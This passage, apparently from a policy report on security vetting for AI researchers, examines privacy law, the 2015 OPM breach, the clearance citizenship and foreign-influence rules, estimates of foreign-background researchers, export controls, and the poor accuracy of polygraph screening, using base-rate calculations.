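A trial judge declined to block the checks, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2008. The court accepted that the government could ask about recent drug use, but thought the question about treatment was probably unconstitutional because it saw no legitimate government interest in the answer once an employee had admitted using drugs. It also held that Form 42 was too broad for the government's purpose of confirming identities and protecting the laboratory.

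The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in January 2011 by eight votes to none, with Justice Kagan not taking part. In the main opinion, Justice Alito assumed that a right to informational privacy existed but concluded that the questions did not violate it. He reasoned that the government was acting as an employer and manager of its own property, which gives it more freedom than it has when it regulates citizens. It had a reasonable interest in a reliable workforce, and private employers often use similar checks. The treatment question could help employees by identifying those who were dealing with a drug problem. The government did not have to show that its questions were necessary or the least intrusive available, and the Privacy Act limited what it could do with the answers.

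The Court had used the same approach in two 1977 cases. In *Whalen v. Roe* it upheld a New York database of prescriptions for certain drugs, and in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* it upheld a law giving archivists custody of former President Nixon's papers. Each time it mentioned an interest in avoiding the disclosure of personal matters but did not define a right. In *Nelson* the government had not asked the Court to rule that no such right existed, so neither side had fully argued the point. Alito preferred caution because the answer would not change the result. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the employees should lose but objected to the assumption. He thought the Constitution contained no such right and that the Court was inviting more lawsuits by refusing to say so.

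*Nelson* would help the government defend vetting at its own laboratories, including vetting of contractors, whom the Court refused to treat differently from civil servants. It is weaker support for compulsory vetting at a private AI company or a university, where the government would be regulating another employer's workforce, possibly with questions much more intrusive than those on SF-85. If a company vetted its staff on its own initiative, constitutional limits would generally not apply, because they restrict governments rather than private employers.

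### What the Privacy Act protects

The Court relied partly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle records about individuals. Agencies may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose. People can generally see their records and ask for corrections, and agencies need their written consent to disclose a record unless an exception applies.

The exceptions are broad. One allows "routine uses", which an agency defines in a published notice and which must be compatible with the reason it collected the information. The list that OPM printed on the 2016 form allows it to pass information to intelligence agencies for intelligence work, and to foreign authorities when it sees signs that someone has broken the law. OPM may also share relevant information with agencies deciding whether to award a contract, licence or grant, so a university researcher's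 file could affect a decision about federal funding. The person investigated gets no advance notice of these disclosures. DCSA now publishes its own list.

The act also lets agencies withhold some things from people who ask to see their own files, including classified material and the identity of a source who spoke on an express promise of confidentiality. Hannah might learn that somebody had accused her of heavy drinking without finding out who, which would make it harder to show that the accuser had a motive to lie.

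Even a clear violation of the Privacy Act may bring no compensation. Stanmore Cooper, a private pilot, sued after one federal agency disclosed his HIV status to another. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover damages for emotional distress, even for an intentional violation, because "actual damages" under the act covers only proven financial loss. For most people, the main harm from having a psychiatric history or an affair exposed is not financial.

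Two other gaps matter more for AI research. The act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so a researcher on a work visa would have no rights under it. It covers records held by federal agencies and by contractors who run record systems for them, but not a company's own personnel files. If companies did the vetting themselves, employees would have to rely on other privacy laws or on whatever their employer promised.

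### The 2015 theft of clearance files

The *Nelson* employees argued that the government might fail to keep their answers secret. Alito replied that the mere possibility of a security failure did not make the questions unconstitutional. Four years later, OPM announced one of the largest thefts of government records in US history.

Hackers copied background-investigation files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in the summer of 2014, according to a later House of Representatives committee inquiry, but OPM did not discover the intrusion until April 2015. It eventually reported that they had taken the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. OPM warned that the theft had very probably affected anyone it had investigated since 2000.

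The files contained much of what people had written on their questionnaires, including their addresses, jobs, relatives and acquaintances, and their health, criminal and financial histories. Some also held investigators' notes from interviews. The hackers took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which people cannot change as they would a stolen password. In a related theft, they took personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, most of whom were among the 21.5 million.

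The theft probably exposed more than 1.8 million outsiders. That figure includes only people whose Social Security numbers were in the files, but applicants also named friends, neighbours and siblings without giving their numbers.

US officials named China as the leading suspect in the theft. If they were right, a foreign government obtained blackmail material from files meant to identify people vulnerable to blackmail. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much the thieves have used the files. A central store of files on AI researchers would be much smaller, but it could be almost as attractive to a spy because it would list the people with access to valuable models, along with their debts, families and past mistakes.

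The government offered victims credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, which Congress extended through September 2026. These services help against fraud but do little against blackmail or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. The government also moved responsibility for investigations to the Defense Department's DCSA, which took over in 2019.

In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed victims' Privacy Act claims to go ahead but rejected an argument that the Constitution required the government to protect personal information from thieves. OPM and a contractor settled the remaining claims in 2022 for $63 million, less than $3 for each person whose data the hackers took. Only victims who could show a financial loss were eligible, and they could claim between $700 and $10,000.

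## Foreign citizenship, family and contacts

Citizenship would probably keep more AI researchers from getting a clearance than drugs, debts and mental health combined. People who are not US citizens normally cannot apply, whereas an applicant with old debts can explain them to an adjudicator. Immigrants who have become citizens can apply, but an adjudicator will want to know about their parents, in-laws and colleagues abroad.

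### The citizenship rule

President Clinton's 1995 order on access to classified information, published in the Federal Register, limits eligibility to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. The same order states that the government does not discriminate by national origin in granting access. The two provisions are legally compatible because citizenship, unlike national origin, can be acquired.

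The wait for permanent residence largely determines how long the rule excludes an immigrant. *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that a Chinese AI professional had to wait about four years for one common type of green card. Indian applicants whose cases came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. Permanent residents must then usually wait another five years before they can apply for citizenship. At those rates, a Chinese researcher would be ineligible for a clearance for about nine years after joining the queue and an Indian researcher for at least 16, even though US officials worry far more about Chinese espionage.

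A non-citizen can occasionally get a Limited Access Authorization, which gives access to some classified information but is not a clearance. The 1995 order allows one only for "compelling reasons", when a foreign employee has special expertise that a particular project needs. The employee may not see anything more sensitive than what the United States has decided it could release to their country, and investigators must be able to examine the last ten years of their life. A Chinese citizen would struggle to meet either condition, since the United States shares little classified information with China and American investigators cannot interview people there. An agency head can make exceptions to further substantial national security interests.

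The Defense Department adds its own limits. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* caps these authorizations at Secret and cancels them when the project ends. The employer must first obtain either an export licence or an official decision that the person may see the information. The person then goes through the type of investigation used for Top Secret, even though their access is limited to Secret. A department checklist republished by STIG Viewer (2025), a website for security standards, also requires that the project urgently need the person's unusual skill and that no suitable US citizen be available, and it rules out interim access.

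These rules might suit a laboratory that needs one foreign specialist for one contract, but a leading AI company could need hundreds or thousands of authorizations for people whose projects change with the research. The company would have to argue each time that no American could do the job.

A scheme for AI researchers would not have to copy the citizenship rule, because the 1995 order covers only classified information. If companies ran checks modelled on the government's, they could approve foreign staff who passed. If the government issued real clearances, as Gekker and colleagues suggest it might, the rule would apply unless the president changed it.

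### How many researchers have foreign backgrounds

The leading AI companies do not publish the citizenship of their staff. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved H-1B visas, a common type of skilled-worker visa, for 219 people at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. This figure excludes permanent residents and people on other visas, and some of the 219 may have left or may not do research. Estimates for the whole field therefore rely on where well-known researchers were born or studied.

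The common claim that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated comes from CSET's study. The study covered the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines papers and citations. These lists contained 217 different people, and public sources showed that at least 152 of them had been born, gone to high school or taken a degree abroad. Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

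The study did not establish anyone's citizenship. Under its definition, an American who took a master's degree in London could count as foreign-educated. CSET thinks most of those with foreign backgrounds arrived before 2010, so many of them have probably become citizens. Most of the 217 people in the study were late in their careers or retired, and they may differ from the younger staff who build current models.

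*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, uses a different measure, treating the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. It covers researchers with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, 38% of those working at US institutions had Chinese first degrees and 37% had American ones, so about 63% had first degrees from outside the United States. This measure would count as American someone who moved from China to California at age five and studied at Berkeley.

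The foreign share was higher in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites MacroPolo's first edition, in which 69% of researchers at US institutions had foreign first degrees. Over the next three years, the share with Chinese first degrees rose from 27% to 38%, while the share with first degrees from other foreign countries fell sharply.

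The table applies the 63% and 70% figures to the narrow and broad cases. The broad case covers conference attendees worldwide, so the last row includes only those likely to work in the United States, assuming that 34.2% do. *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, The Information's summary of the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), gives that figure as the US share of top AI researchers in 2025.

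| Population | Total | Foreign first degree (63%) | Foreign-born or foreign-educated (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow case | 5,000 | 3,150 | 3,500 |
| Broad case, worldwide | 70,000 | 44,100 | 49,000 |
| Broad case, US-based | About 23,900 | About 15,100 | About 16,800 |

These are rough estimates of how many people have a foreign background that vetting might examine. The citizenship rule alone would exclude only some of those in the United States, because others have naturalised. If half had naturalised, the rule would exclude about 1,600 to 1,750 people in the narrow case. The estimates in the worldwide row are probably too low, because they apply American percentages to researchers in other countries, hardly any of whom are likely to be US citizens.

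Some newer figures attributed to MacroPolo look unreliable. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, credits MacroPolo with the finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The same number appears in an unsigned "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on an archive site where MacroPolo had said it would publish no new work. Version 3.0 also puts the share who stay in China at only 11%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts that share at nearly 70% for 2025, which fits much better with Carnegie's finding that China has overtaken the United States as a home for top researchers.

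### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Citizens with ties abroad have to satisfy the adjudicative guidelines in SEAD 4. The main one is Guideline B, foreign influence, which covers the risk that a person feels torn between the United States and another country, or that a foreign government manipulates or threatens them.

A relative abroad counts against an applicant only if the relationship creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. Adjudicators have to consider which country is involved and whether its government targets Americans to get sensitive information. They can have the same concern about anyone who shares the applicant's home, whatever that person's citizenship. Substantial property or business interests abroad can also raise a concern, as can failing to report a foreign contact.

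Ties to China easily meet the "heightened risk" threshold. Administrative judges at the Defense Department's hearing office, who decide disputed clearance cases involving contractors, often describe it as a relatively low standard, met by any risk greater than the normal risk of having family under a foreign government. They also presume that applicants feel affection for, or obligation to, their spouse's immediate family, although applicants can rebut this.

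Applicants can mitigate the concern by showing that their relatives' jobs and circumstances make a conflict unlikely, or that their own ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that they would put its interests first. Casual, infrequent contact is less worrying, and having reported contacts promptly also helps.

Suppose Hannah Pruitt's husband is a permanent resident who calls his parents in Chengdu every Sunday, and one of her regular co-authors works at a university in Shanghai. An adjudicator would probably worry more about the husband, because Hannah lives with him and the adjudicator would presume that she cares about his parents. If her father-in-law designed missiles for the Chinese state, she would have little chance of approval. If he were a retired teacher who knew nothing about her research, her chances would improve, but Chinese officials could still threaten him.

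Hannah's contact with her co-author is easier to explain. They talk too often for her to call the contact casual, but they intend to publish everything they discuss, so a spy would learn little from the collaboration beyond what the published papers would reveal. Her strongest argument overall would be her life in the United States, including her career and family. Adjudicators could reasonably disagree about her case, and the rule that doubt counts against the applicant would hurt her.

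Guideline C, foreign preference, covers people who act as though they prefer another country to the United States, for example by taking a job with a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport. It would matter less to Hannah, who has done nothing like this. A researcher who secretly took a salary from a Chinese military laboratory would have a problem under Guideline C and several others. Dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, and dual citizens may use the rights it gives them as long as they do not conceal doing so or act against US interests.

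Collaborations like Hannah's are normal in AI. Of CSET's 217 leading researchers, 82 had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2021. These leading researchers publish far more than most, so the share among ordinary researchers is probably lower. Even so, an adjudicator used to defence contractors could easily treat these routine collaborations as a warning sign.

### The case for weighing foreign ties

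Governments can threaten people's relatives, and even a loyal researcher might hand over model weights to keep a parent out of prison. This is the best argument for the foreign-influence guideline, and a US prosecution has shown that the danger is real. In 2017, people acting for the Chinese government brought an elderly man from China to the United States to press his son, a former Chinese official living in New Jersey, to return to China. The following year, two men left a note at the son's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In 2023, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three people over the campaign.

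The son was a fugitive official rather than an engineer with access to secrets. His case is good evidence that the Chinese authorities will use relatives to pressure people in the United States, but it helps little in estimating how often they do so to obtain technology. The risk also depends on where the relatives live, so a Chinese-born researcher whose whole family has moved to California may be less exposed than a US-born colleague with in-laws in Shanghai.

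The Just Security article accepts that foreign ties can matter but argues that a person's contacts and conduct should decide the outcome. It cites US defence export rules, under which nationality alone does not prohibit access to defence technology. In some cases companies can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business ties. Such screening seems fairer than a ban on foreign staff, and it could catch a US citizen who secretly takes foreign money.

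The article does not test whether contacts predict espionage better than nationality. The two also overlap. For example, a husband who calls his parents in Chengdu every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Screening for contacts would still affect immigrants more than others, but it would give them specific facts to explain and spare those who no longer have close ties abroad.

Excluding researchers could also strengthen the country the vetting is meant to guard against. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had NeurIPS papers and worked at US institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, whose open models many US startups now use. Yang's departure did not result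 from a failed security check, but it suggests how much one researcher can matter.

Suspicion alone may drive researchers away. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. A vetting scheme that asked many of them about their parents would probably strengthen that feeling, even if it eventually approved them.

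### Bias and outcomes by origin

There is little evidence on whether the clearance system treats people differently by race or origin. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, examined possible barriers for Black Americans. It suggested that unequal treatment elsewhere in society could affect the financial, drug and criminal records that adjudicators weigh. It also suggested that officials might favour people like themselves or judge individuals by assumptions about a group. The study could not measure whether these factors changed decisions, because the clearance process does not collect data on race.

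*A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), a second RAND study, found that investigators and adjudicators can often learn or infer an applicant's race or ethnicity from the file. Their training covers cognitive bias but does not prepare them to deal with applicants from diverse backgrounds. The study recommends asking applicants to volunteer demographic information and analysing it separately from their cases. Like the earlier study, it identifies ways bias could arise but does not measure how much there is.

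The Navy has better data. In *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities*, Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023) linked personnel and clearance records from 2017 to 2019 for nearly 977,000 sailors, marines, reservists, civilians and contractors. They worked with the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, and believed their study was the first of its kind in the federal government. They found no convincing differences by race. For example, among personnel under adjudication, 1.3% of Asians and Pacific Islanders and 1.4% of white people received a statement of reasons, the written notice that an agency may deny or revoke a clearance.

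For service members, Lo and colleagues could also compare people who were US citizens at birth with those who were not. None of the differences was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Not a US citizen at birth | US citizen at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | 1.39% | 1.37% |
| Eligibility denied or revoked | 0.56% | 0.52% |
| Access suspended | 0.59% | 0.62% |
| Security incident report | 2.51% | 2.56% |

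The incident-report figures modestly support the argument that foreign origin is a poor predictor of conduct. But the reports cover much more than espionage, which is too rare to show up in such a comparison, and everyone in this part of the study had already met the Navy's or Marine Corps' entry standards.

The results are of very little use for predicting how a Chinese-born machine-learning researcher would fare. Lo and colleagues grouped birthplaces by region, so "Asia" combines China with US allies such as Japan and the Philippines. They had no birthplace data for civilians or contractors, and the records leave out people who never applied. They also did not study which guidelines caused problems or how long applicants waited, so someone approved after an extra year of investigation into her in-laws would count as an ordinary approval.

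The results are also strangely uniform. Men and women had the same rate, to one decimal place, for every outcome, and age made almost no difference, although one would expect young men to have more arrests and drug problems. Lo and colleagues suggest that standardised procedures or strict entry standards may explain this uniformity. A mistake in matching the two sets of records could also explain it. There is no direct evidence of one, but someone should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

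### Employment-discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or national origin, but it has an exception for national security. An employer may reject or dismiss someone who fails a security requirement for the job if the requirement is part of a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. A defence contractor therefore does not violate Title VII by dismissing an engineer who loses a required clearance.

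An AI company that invented its own foreign-influence test would probably not qualify for the exception, because no statute or order would require the test. The White House's offer to help willing companies with vetting might not change this, since companies can decline it. If such a company rejected US citizens because their parents were Chinese, those applicants could bring an ordinary discrimination claim. A compulsory government scheme would be much more likely to qualify for the exception, so it could leave rejected researchers with less protection than a voluntary one.

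The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not directly prohibit discrimination based on citizenship. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits it in many cases, but mainly protects citizens, refugees, asylees and some permanent residents, so a researcher on a temporary work visa has little protection under it. The Act also makes an exception when a law, executive order or government contract requires citizenship.

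State law can make foreign-influence checks harder for companies. According to the Just Security article, California employers that hire an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate. A spy could learn something from the assessment, but an innocent candidate who cannot see it cannot point out that the investigator has confused her with someone of the same name.

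### The deemed-export rule

The United States already controls foreign researchers' access to some technology without requiring clearances. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If sending the technology there would require a licence, a company needs one before showing it to a foreign employee.

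The Just Security article explains that each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the technology might reach people who should not have it. Officials can attach conditions to an approval, and the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions allow some releases to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Separate, stricter rules cover weapons-related information, and under them the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

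Export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. If Hannah's husband were an engineer with a green card, his employer could show him controlled technology without a licence, although he could not get a clearance. The rule also covers only particular technology. It generally does not cover research that is intended for publication, so Hannah's university would not usually need licences for her foreign colleagues.

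AI models make these limits harder to apply. A model can generate controlled information on request, and a company may not know beforehand whether an answer will contain any. The risk is greatest for staff who test whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A company might file only a handful of applications if just those staff needed licences. If access to the model itself required one, as under the short-lived June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the company might need a licence for every foreign person who used the model at work.

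## Polygraph screening

Some agencies add a polygraph test to the background investigation to cover what records don't show. For example, an investigator can establish that Hannah Pruitt's husband calls his parents in Chengdu, but no record will show whether a Chinese official has ever asked her for a favour. The polygraph does not detect lies, despite being popularly known as a lie detector, and it is a poor way to look for a few spies among thousands of innocent people.

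### How a screening test works

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. In the usual format, the examiner compares the person's reactions to relevant questions and to "comparison" questions, and treats a stronger reaction to the relevant ones as a sign of deception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), a polygraph examination includes both the test and the interrogation around it. A confession during the interrogation can therefore count as a success for the examination even if the charts showed no sign of deception.

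Police mostly use polygraphs to ask about a known event. A question such as whether someone took a particular file home yesterday has a clear true answer. In a screening test there is no specific event to investigate, so the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever had unauthorised contact with foreigners. A researcher whose co-author works for a state university in Shanghai might wonder whether that counts, and could react strongly to the question while answering it honestly. Screening job applicants adds another difficulty, because the agency wants to predict what they will do and can only ask about what they have done.

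A clearance does not by itself require a polygraph. The CIA and the NSA test all their personnel, according to Scher, who lists lie detection among the ways to police an AI treaty. In 2003, 11 federal agencies used polygraphs to screen employees, and most US police departments used them on applicants. The Defense Department has mainly used them in investigations, but also screens people who need access to its most sensitive programmes. In 2026 it tested staff to try to find a leaker, Schneid reports in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (2026).

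### The 2003 review

The most thorough assessment of polygraph screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Department of Energy commissioned it while the department was testing scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The council found 57 studies that met minimal scientific standards and could be used to measure accuracy. Fifty were laboratory studies, covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. In a typical study, some of the volunteers committed a mock crime and then lied about it. The other seven used 582 tests from real criminal investigations.

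The committee measured accuracy with an index, A, that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. It can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the charts than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the field studies. The share of correct results also depends on how many examinees are lying and how strong a reaction the examiner requires before failing someone, so an index of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of results are correct.

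The committee concluded that tests about specific events do much better than chance but are far from perfect. Among studies in which about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

The committee thought even these figures were too favourable. A student who fails a test about a pretend theft loses nothing, whereas an innocent employee may be frightened enough to react like a liar. In the field studies, examiners often knew about the other evidence, and researchers often relied on confessions to decide who had been lying. This biases the results because the test itself may produce a confession, while a liar who passes is unlikely to be questioned further or confess. According to an article published by the Center for Inquiry (2005), a polygraph examiner told Minnesota legislators in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown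 to have made a mistake. Since examiners usually test people when other evidence is weak, few of his mistakes would have been discovered.

There was much less evidence about screening. One usable study covered the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department was using on its staff. The test flagged about 85% of people pretending to be spies and about 22% of those who were not. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because when a truthful person failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation and remove them from the study, but nobody made a similar search among the liars. The only study of real screening, of 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, produced an index of 0.81 and did not meet the committee's minimum standards.

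Several screening studies also found that examiners could not reliably tell which question a person had lied about, even when they could tell that the person had lied about something. The National Research Council points out that an examiner who follows up on the question with the strongest reaction may be pursuing the wrong subject. For example, a researcher who had sold model weights might react to a question about foreign contacts and satisfy the examiner by admitting to an unreported dinner with a visiting professor.

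The committee also worried about stigmatised groups. Research in social psychology suggests that their truthful members may show the reactions that examiners associate with lying. Direct evidence is scarce. In one set of training examinations, truthful Black examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones, but no full report of those data was available, and a later study of 375 tests found no reliable difference. None of the studies that the committee reviewed seems to have tested for this effect in Chinese-born scientists, who would be an obvious concern in an AI scheme.

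### How many innocent people would fail

The committee illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than screening could achieve in practice. At the setting it called "suspicious", examiners fail people readily enough to catch eight of the ten spies, but 1,598 innocent people also fail. At the "friendly" setting, examiners require a much stronger reaction to fail someone, so only 39 innocent people fail, but eight spies pass.

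The friendly test classifies more than 99.5% of people in the example correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

The share of people failing the test who really are spies is its positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

Here s is the share of spies who fail, f is the share of innocent people who fail, and p is the base rate, the share of spies among everyone tested. The top of the fraction is the proportion of examinees who are spies and fail, and the bottom adds the proportion who are innocent and fail.

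On the suspicious setting, 80% of spies and about 16% of innocent people fail the test, and 0.1% of the workforce are spies. Spies who fail therefore make up 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 of the workforce, and innocent people who fail make up 0.16 × 0.999 = 0.15984. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people failing who are spies, is 0.0008 ÷ 0.16064, or about 0.5% (one in 200). On the friendly setting, two of the 41 people who fail are spies, so the PPV rises to about 5%.

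The table applies both settings to the narrow and broad cases, again assuming that one person in 1,000 is a spy or other serious insider threat.

| Population | Insiders | Suspicious setting: insiders who fail | Suspicious setting: innocent people who fail | Friendly setting: insiders who fail | Friendly setting: innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's example, 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
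| Narrow case, 5,000 | 5 | 4 | About 800 | 1 | About 20 |
| Broad case, 70,000 | 70 | 56 | About 11,200 | 14 | About 270 |

A company in the narrow case would have about 800 innocent people and four insiders under suspicion, with no quick way to tell them apart. Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who test positive. The committee found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, so each failure would need a detailed investigation.

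A less accurate test would fail many more innocent people. The National Academies' appendix *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* gives the number who would fail for each spy caught. If the test catches 80% of spies and one person in 1,000 is a spy, then at an accuracy of 0.90 the number is 208, slightly above the figure in the main example. At 0.80 it is 452. In the narrow case, about 1,800 innocent people would fail at that lower accuracy, more than a third of the staff.

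The base rate matters even more than accuracy, and nobody knows what it is for AI researchers. The same suspicious test produces very different results as the base rate changes:

| Share of examinees who are guilty | Share of failures who are guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |

The top row resembles a criminal investigation in which police already have good reason to suspect the people they test, so a detective and a security officer can reasonably hold opposite views of the same machine. The bottom row reflects the committee's remark that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, though others may have gone undetected.

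The right base rate for AI companies also depends on the offence. Far more employees have probably told a friend about an unreleased model than have stolen one for a foreign government. A polygraph would look more useful if a company cared about both equally, but most of the offenders it caught would be people who had talked to a friend.

Agencies seem to have limited false positives by setting the test so that few people fail. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report in which only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3%, reacted significantly or volunteered something important. Such a setting spares most innocent employees, but most spies would pass too. The council's committee estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests during 15 years of spying before he had done considerable damage.

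These calculations also assume that spies don't try to beat the test. The committee thought trained spies might succeed, which would make the polygraph weakest against the people an AI company has most reason to fear.

### Research since 2003

Newer research would have to show that polygraphs are far more accurate to change the result. If one in 1,000 people screened is a real insider and the test catches 80% of insiders, then no more than about one innocent person in 1,250 could fail for half of those who fail to be real insiders. In the committee's optimistic example, about one innocent person in six failed.

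Even the industry's best figures fall well short of this. By 2009, the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, was citing 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy rates between 80% and 98%. Most of the projects concerned specific events, but the association saw no reason to expect much lower accuracy in screening. If a screening test correctly classified 98% of both liars and truthful people, about 100 innocent people in the narrow case would still fail, and they would make up more than 95% of those who failed.

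Supporters also argued that computer scoring had made the test more accurate by removing human error. The committee had considered this and thought that better scoring could help only modestly. A computer can read the charts more consistently, but fear and anxiety produce many of the same bodily reactions as lying, and the charts don't record what caused a reaction.

Congress gave $500,000 for a study of new ways to assess people in security evaluations. In 2006, after a series of workshops, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office reported that there was still little theory linking human reactions to deception. They also called for standard methods of comparing techniques and for data on actual security breaches.

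Some people now hope that AI will detect lies better than the polygraph does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that improved lie detection might help inspectors who interview AI staff, but warns that governments could abuse it. Critics quoted in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) argue that software for reading speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and would compound errors. AI may yet improve at lie detection, as it has at many other tasks, but developers would need a large set of recordings of people known for certain to be lying or telling the truth about espionage, which is hard to obtain.

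### Admissions and deterrence

Most informed defenders of polygraph screening rely less on the charts than on how people behave when they expect to be tested. Someone with something to hide may not apply, an employee may decide against stealing a file, and a nervous examinee may confess. These effects can occur even if the polygraph does not work, as long as people believe it does.

Some evidence supports this defence. When the congressional Office of Technology Assessment reviewed polygraphs in 1983, it found that NSA security adjudicators were more interested in what people admitted during the examination than in the test results. The 2003 committee thought screening probably encouraged admissions and deterred some violations, and the 2006 workshops also credited the polygraph with deterrent value. The CIA has cited research in support of its own programme, but outsiders cannot assess that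 research because it is classified.

The evidence does not show how large these benefits are. The committee based its view on agency reports and indirect research, and was struck by how little was known about what makes a test a deterrent. The Defense Department's count of 290 cases combines strong reactions with useful information, so it does not show how many people confessed to anything serious. A fair test would compare similar groups of employees with and without polygraphs, but espionage is so rare that even a large comparison might find nothing.

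Deterrence may also work badly on machine-learning researchers. Many evaluate classifiers for a living and would recognise the false-positive problem immediately. Reading the 2003 review would give guilty researchers less reason to fear the test and innocent ones more.

Trusting the test too much can also make an agency less safe. The committee met officials who believed that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion, although when the test is set to flag few innocent people, nearly everyone passes, including most spies. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on a 27-year CIA career to warn about the certainty polygraphs can appear to convey.

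Failing a polygraph can have serious consequences even without a formal finding of guilt. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and the effect on morale was "devastating". The committee recommended using a failed test only to start a detailed investigation, and never as a basis for action against an employee. That would protect innocent people from immediate dismissal, but the narrow case would still require about 800 investigations.

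### Polygraphs at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for testing AI researchers comes from the Energy Department. Until 1999, the department used polygraphs only to investigate particular events. Then intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories, and investigators identified Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos, as a suspect. Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts over his handling of classified information but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count, unlawfully retaining national security information.

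President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy in February 1998 to strengthen its defences against spying and to consider polygraphs. The department began screening about 800 people in March 1999. That August it proposed raising the number to 3,000 by including more employees of contractors, who employ most of the laboratories' scientists. In the autumn Congress told it to cover about 13,000. After laboratory employees protested, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December that testing 800 would be enough. Congress instead extended the requirement again the following year.

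The scientists complained mainly that polygraph screening had little scientific basis. A panel reporting to the House intelligence committee in 2000 found very negative attitudes to the tests at the laboratories, some of which it considered irrational. The panel thought polygraphs were essential to counterintelligence, but conceded that they lacked the precision that scientists expect. Another commission, led by the former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, blamed the tests for severe morale problems and recommended screening only people with access to the most sensitive information.

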